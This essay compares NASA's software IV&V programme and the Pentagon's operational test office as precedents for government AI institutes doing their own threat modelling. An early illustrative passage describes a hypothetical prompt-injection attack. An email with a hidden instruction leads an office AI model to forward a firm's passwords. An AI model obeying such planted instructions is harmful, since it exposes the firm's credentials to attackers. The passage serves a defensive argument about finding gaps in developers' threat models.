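# Independent verification in space and defence as a precedent for government AI threat modelling

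## Checking a builder's claims by doing the analysis again

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) means that people outside a project check whether its product meets the written requirements and does what its users need. Organisations use it mostly where a fault could kill someone or lose a mission. Two American government bodies apply this principle at large scale. NASA's IV&V Program examines spacecraft software, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of weapons with ordinary troops. Governments that now test advanced AI models must decide, as NASA and the Pentagon did, how much of the analysis to do themselves and how much to take from the company that built the model.

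Builders are unreliable as the only judges of their own work for two reasons. First, they can fail to see their own mistakes. *IV&V Surveillance*, a NASA guidance page for the agency's software projects, explains that developers are attached to what they have made, find it uncomfortable to imagine being wrong, and cannot be completely objective however many people they add to the team. Second, they have an interest in the result. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit report by the NASA Office of Inspector General, says that developers have "an inherent conflict" in proving that their software works. Having other people check the work helps even when nobody doubts the builder's good faith, but it does little about the conflict of interest if those people answer to the builder's managers or are paid from the builder's budget.

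### Reading, repeating and starting afresh

A hypothetical company is about to release an AI model that can read email, browse the web and run programs for an office worker. To assess the risk from hackers, the company imagines an unskilled criminal who asks the model for a program to break into a bank. It works out that the model would need to find a flaw in the bank's systems, write code that exploits the flaw, and repair the code when it fails. It tests the model on 100 tasks of this kind, the model completes four, and the company concludes that the risk is low.

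The company has missed a route of attack. A criminal could email a firm that already uses the model and hide an instruction in the text to forward the firm's passwords. The model reads the email in normal use and follows the instruction. Nobody has to write any code, so the score of four in 100 is irrelevant to this danger.

The company's reasoning is a *threat model*, an explicit account of who or what could cause harm with or through an AI system, what steps that would take, and what capabilities each step needs. A government office could check it in three ways.

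It could read the company's report and ask whether the tasks were hard enough and whether four successes in 100 support the word "low". IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional body whose Standard 1012 covers verification and validation, allows a review of the developer's test results as a substitute when a project reuses old software and fuller evidence is missing. IEEE lists several drawbacks, including that the scope of the original testing limits the review and that the review is "not a totally independent analysis".

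The office could repeat the company's tests. Running the 100 tasks again would expose a miscounted score, a faulty grading program or a set-up that made the model look weaker than it is. If the office also gets four, it has confirmed the number but learned nothing about the email, because none of the tasks involves an email.

It could instead start from its own account of what could go wrong. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the working procedure for the agency's analysts, describes a closely related method. To assess security, the analysts trace an attack from the point where an attacker gets in, along a pathway through the whole system, to a consequence that matters for the mission. They judge the attack's likelihood mainly by whether access and exploitation are technically feasible, but also by what the attacker can do and how much of the necessary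 information is exposed. An analyst who applied this to the office model would list the ways in, including the inbox, before writing any tests. A government body does *parallel threat modelling* when it builds its own threat model of an AI system in this way, instead of only reviewing the developer's.

The boundaries are not strict, since a sharp reader of the report may well think of the email. But she starts from the company's list and has to notice what is missing, which is harder than making a new list. A new analysis can also reduce concern. NASA points out that attackers cannot exploit every weak component when the whole system is considered, so an outside analyst may find that a danger on the developer's list could not lead to harm.

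A fresh analysis may not find the missing route either. The office's analysts may have trained in the same places as the company's and read the same papers, and may overlook the email too. A *shared blind spot* is a fault or route to harm that two analysts both tend to miss, so that the second adds little. IEEE recognises this problem where engineers build a second version of a program to compare with the original, since an error in the second version can hide a similar error in the original. It adds that the likelihood of two independent sources making similar errors "should be small or unlikely". IEEE gives no data to support this expectation, and much of the argument for parallel threat modelling depends on it.

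### Verification, validation and operational testing

*Verification* is checking that a product meets its written requirements. *Validation* is checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. NASA training slides (2014) describe validation as checking whether the engineers built the right system, and verification as checking whether they built it correctly.

Suppose the invented company had a written requirement that the model refuse requests for malicious code. A verifier sends such requests, sees the model refuse them, and marks the requirement as met. The email attack breaks no requirement, because nobody wrote one about instructions hidden in incoming mail. A validator asks whether a firm can safely give the model access to its inbox, and so has a reason to check for such instructions. An omission from a threat model is the same kind of fault. More careful checking against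 the threat model will not find it, because the threat model itself is incomplete.

A committee that reviewed Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s reported, in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, that practitioners treated verification and validation as one activity. NASA's analysts cover both by asking whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will refrain from what it is not supposed to do, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. Ordinary product testing mostly checks the first of these, while AI threat modelling is mostly about the other two. The list of forbidden behaviours and hostile conditions to test has no natural end.

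*Operational testing*, the military's version of validation, means testing a weapon with ordinary military users under realistic combat conditions rather than against technical specifications. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as both the field test and the evaluation of its results, done to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A radio can reach its specified range on a test bench but still be useless to a tired soldier in gloves. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be to replace exam questions with a trial involving the sort of people who might misuse the model or depend on it, using the tools they would really have.

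### What makes a checker independent

The 2004 edition of IEEE's standard defines independence by three parameters: technical, managerial and financial. The current edition, IEEE (2025), replaced one from 2016. NASA's software assurance standard still uses the same three parameters in nearly the same words.

*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in building the system and, most importantly, form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They also use their own tools. Where that would cost too much, they may share the developer's tools after testing them for errors that could hide errors in the system.

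How independently checkers should form their understanding is disputed. The Shuttle committee wanted them to do so "without influence from the development team" in all instances. NASA is less strict, and its checkers typically work with the developers to understand the evidence, then form their own view of the project from its documents. They could hardly do otherwise, since nobody can analyse a spacecraft without knowing how it works. But a developer's documents contain the developer's assumptions, and an analyst who starts with the invented company's threat model may keep thinking of hackers writing code.

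*Managerial independence* means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation and decide for themselves which parts to examine, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow. IEEE and NASA both include the choice of techniques here, although it may seem a technical matter. The checkers report their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

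*Financial independence* means that someone outside the development organisation controls the checking budget, so that a project in trouble cannot take money from it. The test is who can cut off the funds. NASA adds that the checkers need not control the money themselves, provided that they have enough to finish the work and nobody uses it to put pressure on them.

A checker can have one of these without the others. When the Shuttle committee did its review, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, which made it managerially independent. Part of its money for this work came from the Shuttle programme all the same. IEEE sorts the common arrangements by how much of each kind they preserve:

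| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation, reporting outside the development effort | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
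| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, checking that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The grades are open to argument because IEEE and the Shuttle committee describe the modified form differently. IEEE treats it as financially independent because the checking has a separate budget. The Shuttle committee said that a single organisation directs and funds both teams, and it did not list financial independence among the kinds of independence that the form keeps. By either description, an AI company's in-house safety team is internal at best. A government body with its own staff, managers and appropriation looks classical on paper.

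The three parameters do not determine what analysts can access. NASA's analysts write their rights to see proprietary and classified material into each project's plan, which they can do because NASA is usually the customer. A government office that wants to examine a commercial AI model is not a customer, so it lacks this basis for securing access.

### The two offices and the AI institutes

NASA established its independent verification programme in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993, after the inquiries that followed the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The analysts work alongside a mission while its software is still in development, because defects cost more to fix later. NASA says development teams are orders of magnitude larger than the teams that check their work, so the analysts cannot examine everything. They first assess for themselves which functions carry the most risk, then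 do a fresh analysis of only those parts.

Congress created the Pentagon test office in 1983. Its director is a civilian, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, who may take views directly to the secretary of defense without any other official's agreement. The armed services carry out much of the testing and must report their results to the director. For major programmes, as the National Academies describe the law, the director then gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Full production cannot begin until the initial operational test is complete. The office supervises the testing of the weapon programmes on its *oversight list*. It is therefore a mixed case, because it judges evidence that others often gather but also has authority over how they gather it.

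A *government AI institute* is a state body that evaluates advanced AI models. The United States has one within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and became CAISSI in 2026 (here, "the US centre"). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The US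 centre and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also carried out a joint pre-deployment evaluation, which NIST reported when both still had "safety" in their names. The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An institute can run many such evaluations and still be working through the developers' list of dangers, whereas parallel threat modelling requires it to draw up its own.

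### Three views of the precedent

Supporters of parallel threat modelling hold that governments need their own analysts because nobody else can tell a developer what it has left out. They can cite the US Air Force, which told the Shuttle committee that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that the mere presence of a capable team gave developers a reason to take more care.

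Critics answer that separate checkers duplicate work and delay it. The Air Force had seen some of this too. The further the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them. In AI, White House advisers including the investor David Sacks have similarly warned that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of models, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and some officials objected that an executive order gave a new group work that the US centre was already doing. That second objection is about overlap between two government bodies, which is a different problem from overlap between a government body and a developer.

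A more basic doubt is that general-purpose AI may be too different from spacecraft software and weapons for the comparison to hold. A spacecraft has a mission and a weapon has a military purpose, and in both cases the government is the customer and can specify what it wants. A general-purpose AI model has no single mission. Its developer cannot list everyone who will use it, and the people who most concern a threat modeller are trying to do things that no requirements document describes. If the difference is that great, the record at NASA and the Pentagon, good or bad, would tell governments little about what their AI institutes should do.

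## NASA's case for analysts outside the project

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart during launch in January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in a joint of one of the solid rocket boosters; software was not the cause. But the presidential commission that investigated the loss also found serious weaknesses in how NASA managed safety, and the agency set up a headquarters safety office the same year. NASA then asked a committee of outside experts to examine how Shuttle engineers judged risk.

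### The argument after Challenger

Shuttle engineers had to write a justification for keeping any part whose failure could be catastrophic. According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), the people responsible for the design wrote most of these justifications themselves. The one for the boosters' solid rocket motor, dated December 1982, listed 18 motors without a failure, eight ground firings and five flights without a leak, and successful tests of 1,076 joints on the Titan III rocket. It left out the differences between the Titan's joints and the Shuttle's, the O-ring erosion on the second Shuttle flight, and a failure during a burst test. The Council's committee thought such documents were arguments for the design rather than assessments of its risk, and it could find no independent, detailed analysis of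 them.

The committee had much less to criticise in the Shuttle's software. Typically one error was found in its roughly half a million lines of code after the final inspection, and a software problem had disrupted only one mission, by delaying a launch. The weakness was that IBM both wrote the main flight software and checked it, using a second group under the same contract. The audit office of Congress found that the heads of the two groups reported to the same IBM manager (GAO, 1991). For military aircraft, a wholly separate organisation did the checking. In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration used engineers who were on the manufacturer's payroll but answered to the regulator.

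Later accounts describe the committee's recommendation as broader than it was. The NASA Office of Inspector General quotes the committee as saying that responsibility for software IV&V should lie outside the Shuttle programme and the centres that developed and operated the Shuttle. In the original recommendation, the committee referred to responsibility for *approving* that work, and said the existing organisations should continue with activities that support it. An outside body could approve IBM's checks by reading them carefully, without redoing any. NASA did more than the committee had strictly asked when it gave outside analysts the software itself to examine.

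NASA took that step under pressure. In March 1988 the House science committee urged NASA to set up independent checks, and in May NASA widened a contract with Intermetrics, a company that had no part in writing the Shuttle's software. By 1991 the Shuttle's managers planned to stop paying for these checks because they considered their own good enough. NASA asked for another outside review, which produced the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the final report of the Shuttle committee discussed earlier. The independent checks cost $3.2 million a year, out of about $100 million for developing and assuring the software. The committee concluded that the process was inadequate without them, and NASA made them permanent.

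This second committee based its case partly on gaps in the developers' inspections, which paid little attention to abnormal situations such as crew errors and hardware failures. A study for NASA had found that handling rare conditions better in design and early testing could prevent over half of the failures in its sample and over two-thirds of the most severe ones. The inspections also mostly compared one description of the software with a more detailed one, such as a module's requirements with its design. A design could match its requirements and still fail because the requirements were wrong.

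In May 1992 the crew of the Shuttle *Endeavour* nearly had to abandon the rescue of an Intelsat satellite because a routine that calculated the approach to the satellite could not reach an answer. The routine compared very precise values for the Shuttle's position and speed with less precise limits. Controllers got round the problem by sending up a suitable value from the ground. The committee traced the fault to erroneous requirements. NASA had not classed the routine as critical, so the committee also used the incident to argue that Intermetrics should examine some functions outside that class.

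### A building in West Virginia

While the Shuttle's managers were still trying to end the outside checks, Congress paid for a building to house such work. An October 1991 spending law required NASA to give West Virginia University $10 million to establish an IV&V facility. In January 1992 NASA awarded the money to the university's research corporation, which was to own the building on completion. The building, in Fairmont, 23 miles from the university's main campus, was finished in May 1994.

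NASA (2023) dates the programme to 1993 and calls it a direct result of the recommendations made after the *Challenger* accident. Those recommendations explain why NASA wanted analysts outside its projects. They do not mention West Virginia; the choice of that site came from the spending law.

The programme took another decade to reach its present position within NASA. According to NASA's 2014 training slides, it began under the headquarters safety office and moved in 1996 to the Ames Research Center in California, where it concentrated on research. In 2000 it moved to the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. In 2003 the safety office regained responsibility for its work, and NASA began to fund it from agency-wide overhead. NASA added IV&V to its software engineering rules, NPR 7150.2A, in 2009.

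### How NASA chooses what to examine

The Inspector General set out the selection process as it stood in 2014, under that edition of the rules:

1. The Office of the Chief Engineer asked every NASA location for a list of the software it was developing.
2. From this inventory it picked the projects where failure was most likely and would do the most harm. At the top of NASA's scale, a single software failure could kill someone or destroy the spacecraft. At the bottom, several failures together would lose some data or inconvenience an operator.
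3. For each selected project, the NASA programme wrote an execution plan. The plan told the project who would examine its software, by what methods, what they would produce and how they would report.
4. A board of advisers reviewed the selection and recommended to the head of the safety office which projects to fund.

A project that qualified but received no funding, as happened to four of 17 in the 2014 financial year, could obtain a waiver.

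Greg Blaney, then the programme's director, said in a NASA podcast recorded after July 2019 that the early choices of missions for IV&V were "kind of subjective". By then, NASA's written rules required IV&V on every mission in its top category, which he described as those that carry people. NASA also required it for missions in the second category if their software was in one of the two highest classes, meaning that the mission was expensive or very important to the agency.

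Even on these missions, the analysts examine only the most critical capabilities. Software therefore gets outside review only if both its project and its function within that project are selected. Both selections depend on predicting where failure would matter, and that kind of prediction proved wrong for *Endeavour*'s approach routine.

### Three questions at every stage

The analysts' three questions concern intended behaviour, forbidden behaviour and adverse conditions. Suppose a probe must fire its engine for 20 minutes to enter orbit around a planet. The first question is whether the software starts and stops the engine on time. The second is whether anything could make the software fire the engine at the wrong moment, perhaps during a routine test of the fuel valves. The third is what the software does if something goes wrong during the burn. If the computer restarts after 12 minutes,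 the software might resume for the remaining eight, begin another 20, or leave the engine off.

The analysts follow the software through its development, so they can consider the restart at several stages. At the requirements stage, they check whether any requirement covers a restart. If none does, the gap takes little work to fix. Once there is a design, they check whether the probe stores the elapsed time somewhere that survives a restart. Once the code is written, automated tools can scan it for common mistakes without running it, a technique called static code analysis. Finally, the analysts check whether the developer's tests include a restart during the burn. If not, they can report the omission or run that test themselves.

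The analysts get most of their material from the developer, including the requirements, the descriptions of how components connect, the code and the test scripts, so they depend on the developer's openness. According to the National Academies, the second Shuttle committee encountered a perception, "which may or may not be correct", that contractors could withhold vital information from their overseers on commercial grounds.

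The analysts' own contributions include their ranking of the risks, the attack pathways described earlier, and their test equipment. NASA set up an independent test capability in 2011. Its simulators imitate a spacecraft's hardware entirely in software, so the analysts can test before the real hardware exists. They can also introduce faults they choose themselves, including ones the developer never thought of. However, the tests depend on how accurately the simulator models the hardware, and a model based on the developer's documents will reproduce any mistakes in them.

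A similar problem arises in how the analysts divide their time. Blaney said his team gives little attention to areas where a developer follows its processes and does very good work, and concentrates on weaker ones. This is sensible with limited staff. But the second Shuttle committee had found software exposed to wrong requirements "despite rigorous inspections", and a checker who relies on signs of good process will tend to miss such mistakes.

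The analysts spend only part of the programme's effort asking for themselves what could go wrong and building tests for it, but this is the closest precedent for parallel threat modelling. It relies on access to the developer's working material from an early stage.

### What happens to a finding the project rejects

The analysts grade each problem by severity. On the Shuttle's scale, according to the National Research Council, a severity 1 error could threaten life, while severities 4 and 5 covered very minor mistakes in code or documents. A separate label marked potentially deadly errors that could occur only if the crew broke established procedure or the Shuttle exceeded its physical limits. The Shuttle programme could also grant a waiver, accepting a known error as a risk and flying anyway. The people responsible for flying the mission made the final decision.

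Intermetrics' experience shows how little effect outside advice could have under this arrangement. GAO found that NASA had implemented six of the company's 219 recommendations. NASA had ruled that 133 were invalid or needed no change to the software, deferred 29 as minor, and left 51 waiting for analysis or review. Intermetrics could have appealed to NASA headquarters but never did, and the head of its avionics division said the company had agreed with NASA's handling in every case so far.

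The figure of six is less damning than it looks because the Shuttle was already flying, and NASA normally saved changes for scheduled updates unless safety or a particular mission required them sooner. A reasonable recommendation might therefore wait years. Still, a company that depends on a client for its contract has reason not to appeal to the client's superiors, so its agreement is weak evidence that NASA handled the recommendations well.

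The Fairmont programme usually starts while a developer can still change the software cheaply, and it reports a very different result. Blaney said developers accept 95 or 96 per cent of its findings. When they resist, he said, the team tries to persuade them, and he did not mention any power to block a launch. In one case, three NASA projects whose systems would eventually have to work together were using different identifying codes for the same piece of data. His team warned that this would cause confusion. The projects proposed translating between the codes with a spreadsheet, and Blaney spent about a year talking them out of it.

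The acceptance rate is the programme's own figure. It could mean that the analysts are right nearly every time, or that they have learned to raise findings that projects will accept. Blaney also could not show what the work was worth in money. He said that other industries typically claim a return of $10 for every dollar spent on such checks, but that he had given up calculating one for NASA because each mission is one of a kind and nobody can fly it again without the analysts.

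### Who advises and who does the work

A control board within the Shuttle programme decided which functions the Shuttle's outside checkers could investigate, and the Shuttle office supplied their whole budget. The second committee judged the checkers technically independent but found "little managerial or financial independence".

The Fairmont programme has more freedom within a project than in choosing projects. In 2014 the board that advised on funding included a representative of each mission directorate, the headquarters divisions that run NASA's missions. The directors of Goddard and of the NASA programme, the agency's chief engineer and its chief information officer also had seats. Officials whose missions might be scrutinised therefore had a say in which projects the analysts examined.

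A directorate could use its seat on the board to keep the analysts away from a troubled project. It could equally ask for more of them, since projects do not normally pay for the service and it was in short supply. The head of the safety office chaired the board and received its recommendation, which limited what any one directorate could do. The Inspector General concluded that NASA identified the right projects for IV&V, and criticised only what happened to those that then did not receive it. This is somewhat reassuring, but an audit of the criteria might not reveal pressure exerted in a meeting.

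The programme still receives some money from projects. In Blaney's time, about a quarter of its budget came from outside clients or from parts of NASA that paid for extra work. A project that pays for extra analysis of its own software can withdraw that funding.

The second limit is that contractors have done most of the work. In May 2014 the programme had 273 people, of whom 224 were contractors, 44 were civil servants and five worked for the university. Blaney later put the numbers at 275 contractors and 51 civil servants. Contractors can still be independent of a project if it does not pay them, and in Fairmont their pay comes mostly from the programme. But their employer may want other work from NASA. Intermetrics was in this position on the Shuttle, where it also held an engineering contract. The Shuttle's managers were pleased with its engineering work and intended to keep it when they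 dropped the company's checking work.

NASA has recently moved some of these jobs in-house. NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026) reports that the engineer Fletcher Newell and 48 colleagues were sworn in as civil servants on 10 August 2026. If the programme still had about as many civil servants as in Blaney's time, this roughly doubled their number to 100. The programme's web page, *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility*, gives a total staff of more than 275, so contractors would remain the majority.

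Independence may not have been NASA's reason for moving the Fairmont analysts into the civil service. Finance staff at Goddard made the same move later that month, and NASA attributed their conversion to a directive that brought mission-critical jobs into the civil service to strengthen the agency's technical skills. The analysts' jobs no longer depend on the renewal of a contract, but they now work directly for the agency whose missions they check.

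## The Pentagon's case for a test director outside the military services

The Pentagon test office has a firmer basis than NASA's Fairmont analysts, because Congress set out its director's powers in law, while NASA can rewrite most of the rules that keep its analysts independent. The conflict of interest was also clearer at the Pentagon than at NASA. The Army, Navy and Air Force each decided which weapons they needed, bought them, and then judged whether they worked. An officer who had spent years arguing for a weapon could lose it if the trials went badly.

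### The rifle and the gun

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which campaigns against government waste and misconduct, writes in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that Congress created the office after "horror stories" about M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun.

The M16 rifle's troubles dated from the 1960s, but both it and the Sergeant York gun were in the news shortly before the law passed. POGO cites *Atlantic* articles by James Fallows on the rifle (June 1981) and Gregg Easterbrook on the gun (October 1982). The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new testing office, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) protesting recent cuts to the testing office, and the measure became law on 24 September 1983. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, did not cancel the Sergeant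 York until August 1985.

The cancellation therefore cannot have been a reason for the law. In 1983 the gun programme was still running despite poor test results, which was arguably a better argument for an outside judge than a cancellation would have been. If the Pentagon had already dropped the gun, defenders of the old system could have said that the system caught its own failures.

The rifle case mainly supports realistic trials. Testers had already seen the gun fail, so that case is about who should judge the results. Congress let the services keep running the trials but had a civilian with no stake in any weapon's success oversee the trials.

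### The director's position and access

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the president to choose the director on fitness alone, regardless of party. The president can remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director and staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. The director may advise on developmental testing, the engineers' own trials during design, but may not be made responsible for it. This restriction keeps the director from having to judge a design the office helped to shape.

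The director's statutory reporting line has weakened. The law once required the director to report to the secretary of defense personally, with no intervening review. Congress removed that requirement in November 1993, and in October 1994 it added the director's current right to take views directly to the secretary. That right protects a director who has bad news, but it doesn't establish who supervises the office day to day.

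The director has broad rights of access. These include receiving the services' test results, sending observers to the preparations as well as the trial, and seeing any Department of Defense record that the director considers necessary. In 2018 Congress added prompt access to data about the computer models that the services propose to use in testing. Section 139 gives no equivalent right to search a manufacturer's files.

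The director's annual report goes to the secretary, the services and Congress at the same time, by 31 January. The director must ask the services for comments and print them in an appendix, but sets the deadline and can issue the report without comments that arrive late. If the report is classified or restricted, Congress must also receive a version with no limits on circulation. In July 2026 the office withdrew 25 years of reports from its public website, and a dispute followed, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Section 139 does not plainly settle that dispute, because it does not mention publication.

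Congress revised section 139 in December 2025. The current text, reproduced online with its notes in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also gives the director a new duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the defence acquisition system, the Pentagon's process for buying weapons. A director could meet that duty by finding faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, but officials in a hurry could also cite it against a director who wanted a longer test.

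### What the director can block

The director's strongest power is to block a trial before it begins. Under Title 10, section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the services may not start operational testing of a major programme until the director has approved the test plan in writing, including its projected funding. Full production cannot begin until after the initial test, so a director who rejects a weak plan delays both the test and full production. In the meantime, the manufacturer can build only small early batches.

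| Decision | What the director can do |
|---|---|
| Start an operational test of a major programme | Block it by withholding written approval |
| Set the number of weapons bought for that test | Decide the number |
| Begin full production | Report first, but not forbid it |
| Use the weapon, or release money to buy it, before the full-production decision | Report as soon as practicable, but not forbid it |
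| Waive live-fire testing | Advise; the secretary decides and certifies the reasons to Congress |

After the trial, the director must report to the secretary and the defence committees in Congress before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full production, but cannot veto that decision. The committees receive the same text as the secretary, who can attach comments but cannot soften the findings. Congress can then refuse to pay for the weapon. The director's influence at this stage depends on whether anyone who controls funding reads the report and acts on it.

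Congress has removed the director's blocking power for some programmes. A December 2025 law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, creates an alternative route for programmes that the secretary designates and for new programmes relating to software and associated hardware. These programmes are exempt from the initial operational test. The director may not require a particular test plan or insist on approving tests in advance, but gets unrestricted access to the services' raw test data and evaluates it throughout each programme's life.

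A good argument for this arrangement is that continuous access to data could suit software better than a single large test before full production. Developers may change software every few weeks, so such a test reveals little about the version troops will use a year later. But an evaluator who cannot require a test must work with the data the service chose to collect. Some of that data may come from the manufacturer, and the services must have a process for validating it independently only "if needed". The secretary has until December 2028 to report to Congress on how well the new route works.

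### One vehicle from plan to verdict

Suppose the Army wants a new armoured vehicle to carry nine soldiers into battle, and buys it by the traditional route. The vehicle goes on the office's oversight list because it is expensive enough to count as a major programme or because the director designates it as one. The list had 173 programmes in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A member of the director's staff, called an action officer, follows the vehicle.

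Not every programme gets this attention. Some of the action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases, to avoid certain testing requirements. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes were on the list, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, which takes the figures from GAO.

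The Army's own test agency drafts the plan for the vehicle. It proposes a three-day mock battle, fought only in daylight, between a company of ordinary soldiers and an enemy with rockets. The action officer objects that the Army intends to fight at night and that a likely enemy has drones. The director withholds approval until the Army adds night fighting and drones to the plan. The office has changed what the Army will learn, although it will not run any part of the trial.

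The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test. A factory technician who tuned the engines every evening would make the vehicle look more reliable than it would be in war. If the Army plans to have such technicians maintain the vehicle in combat, they are allowed to do the same work in the test. Firms that helped develop the vehicle may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless their only role was to test it for the government.

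Soldiers drive in the mock battle while the Army's testers record what happens and the office's observers watch. Afterwards the Army reports 20 breakdowns and blames 12 of them on the crews. The office's analysts review the records without repeating the trial and find that nine of those 12 began when a driver caught the same badly placed lever. They disagree with the Army and attribute those nine breakdowns to a design fault, because ordinary crews will keep catching the lever.

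Separately, the Army fires at the vehicle. Congress added this live-fire requirement in 1986, after what POGO calls unrealistic survivability tests of the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle. Under section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, testers must load the vehicle with all the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat, then fire the kinds of munitions an enemy would probably use against it. They must focus mainly on the danger to the people inside, and test early enough for engineers to correct the design before full production. For missiles and munitions, testers fire the weapon at realistic targets to see whether it destroys them.

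The director has less authority over live-fire tests than over the mock battle. The secretary is responsible for the report to Congress under section 4172, while the director monitors and reviews the testing under section 139. The secretary can waive the full tests on the grounds that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must explain to Congress how the Pentagon will evaluate the vehicle instead. The Pentagon may, for example, combine shots at separate components with computer modelling.

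The office then gives its opinion on the vehicle. *Effective* means the soldiers could carry out their mission with it. *Suitable* means they could keep it running and use it in the field. *Survivable* means the vehicle and its crew could withstand attack. If the director finds the vehicle effective and survivable but unsuitable because of the breakdowns, the Army can still get permission for full production without moving the lever, once Congress has the report.

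The office could not have reached its opinion from paperwork alone, because Section 4171 does not count an assessment as an operational test if it relies exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents. Congress thus ruled out, for weapons, checks in which a government office only reads what the developer has written.

The test director's office is less independent in its funding than in its judgement. The president's budget lists the office's funding separately, so the Army cannot take away the action officer's salary, but each programme pays for its own tests. A programme short of money therefore has a reason to propose a smaller test. The main safeguard is that the director must approve the projected funding.

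### Analysts from outside the office

The office has long relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation. POGO says contractors historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise. IDA also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When the 2025 cuts stopped work under IDA's contract, the office's staff had trouble accessing that data for about two months, according to GAO, even though the director still had the legal right to see it.

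Congress has since confirmed in law that research centres like IDA may help the office plan and monitor tests, collect and analyse data, and draft reports. The law also lets them provide technical support to the offices that manage the weapons. If the same analysts helped an Army project office with its vehicle and then helped the director judge it, they would have an interest in the result.

The director may not hire advisers who took part in developing, producing or testing the same system for a service or another defence contractor. The director can waive this rule in writing after taking steps to ensure impartiality, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver. Intermetrics faced no such legal restriction on doing both engineering and checking work on the Shuttle. The rule applies only to work on the same system, though, so a research body can still depend on the department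 for most of its income.

### Who writes the enemy

Whoever designs the enemy in a mock battle greatly influences the result. An armoured vehicle, for example, may pass easily against rockets fired from the front but fail against cheap drones that hit its thin roof. The Pentagon therefore uses a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, which describes the enemy capabilities that a weapon will probably face, instead of letting the manufacturer choose the enemy.

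The services and defence agencies write these threat reports, according to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, an unofficial guide to Pentagon buying. A programme on the oversight list needs its own report unless both the test director and the official who approves the programme's progress agree to waive it. The director can therefore insist on a written threat assessment even when the programme's managers do not want one.

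The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) validates the threat report for major programmes that the department's central acquisition officials decide on. For major programmes that a service controls, and for all smaller ones, the service validates its own report, which in IEEE's terms is closer to an internal check. A service could exaggerate the threat to justify buying a weapon, or understate it to help the weapon pass its tests. DIA has less reason to do either because it does not buy the weapon.

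AcqNotes bases this account on an acquisition instruction that the Pentagon replaced in 2020, so some details of the division of work may have changed, but the basic obligation remains. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.86* (2020) makes the under secretary for acquisition responsible for directing the services to include threat intelligence in all relevant purchases, and for monitoring whether that intelligence is sufficient. A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2021) still has a section on VOLT reports.

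AcqNotes' *Intelligence & Security* explains that the reports help managers compare a planned weapon with the threats it is likely to face when it is first ready for use. A U.S. Space Force instruction extends the period to the capability's whole expected life. To reduce surprise, the Space Force also asks officials to identify new technologies that would seriously weaken what they plan to buy. If the armoured vehicle will enter service in 2032, analysts have to judge which drones an enemy will have then, and which it may have 20 years later. These judgements are still forecasts after they have been validated.

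VOLT reports are the closest thing NASA or the Pentagon has to a government-owned threat model. Their writers have access to secret intelligence and do not work for the manufacturer. In the invented case of the office AI model, a similar rule would have required someone outside the company to describe the attacker.

Parallel threat modelling produces a second account of the threat to compare with the developer's, whereas the Pentagon has tended to give everyone the same account. According to AcqNotes, the System Threat Assessment Report, the predecessor of the VOLT report, was the main threat reference for both a weapon's test plan and the documents that set out what the weapon must do. If that report omitted drones, the designers would leave a vehicle's roof thin and the testers would have no reason to attack it.

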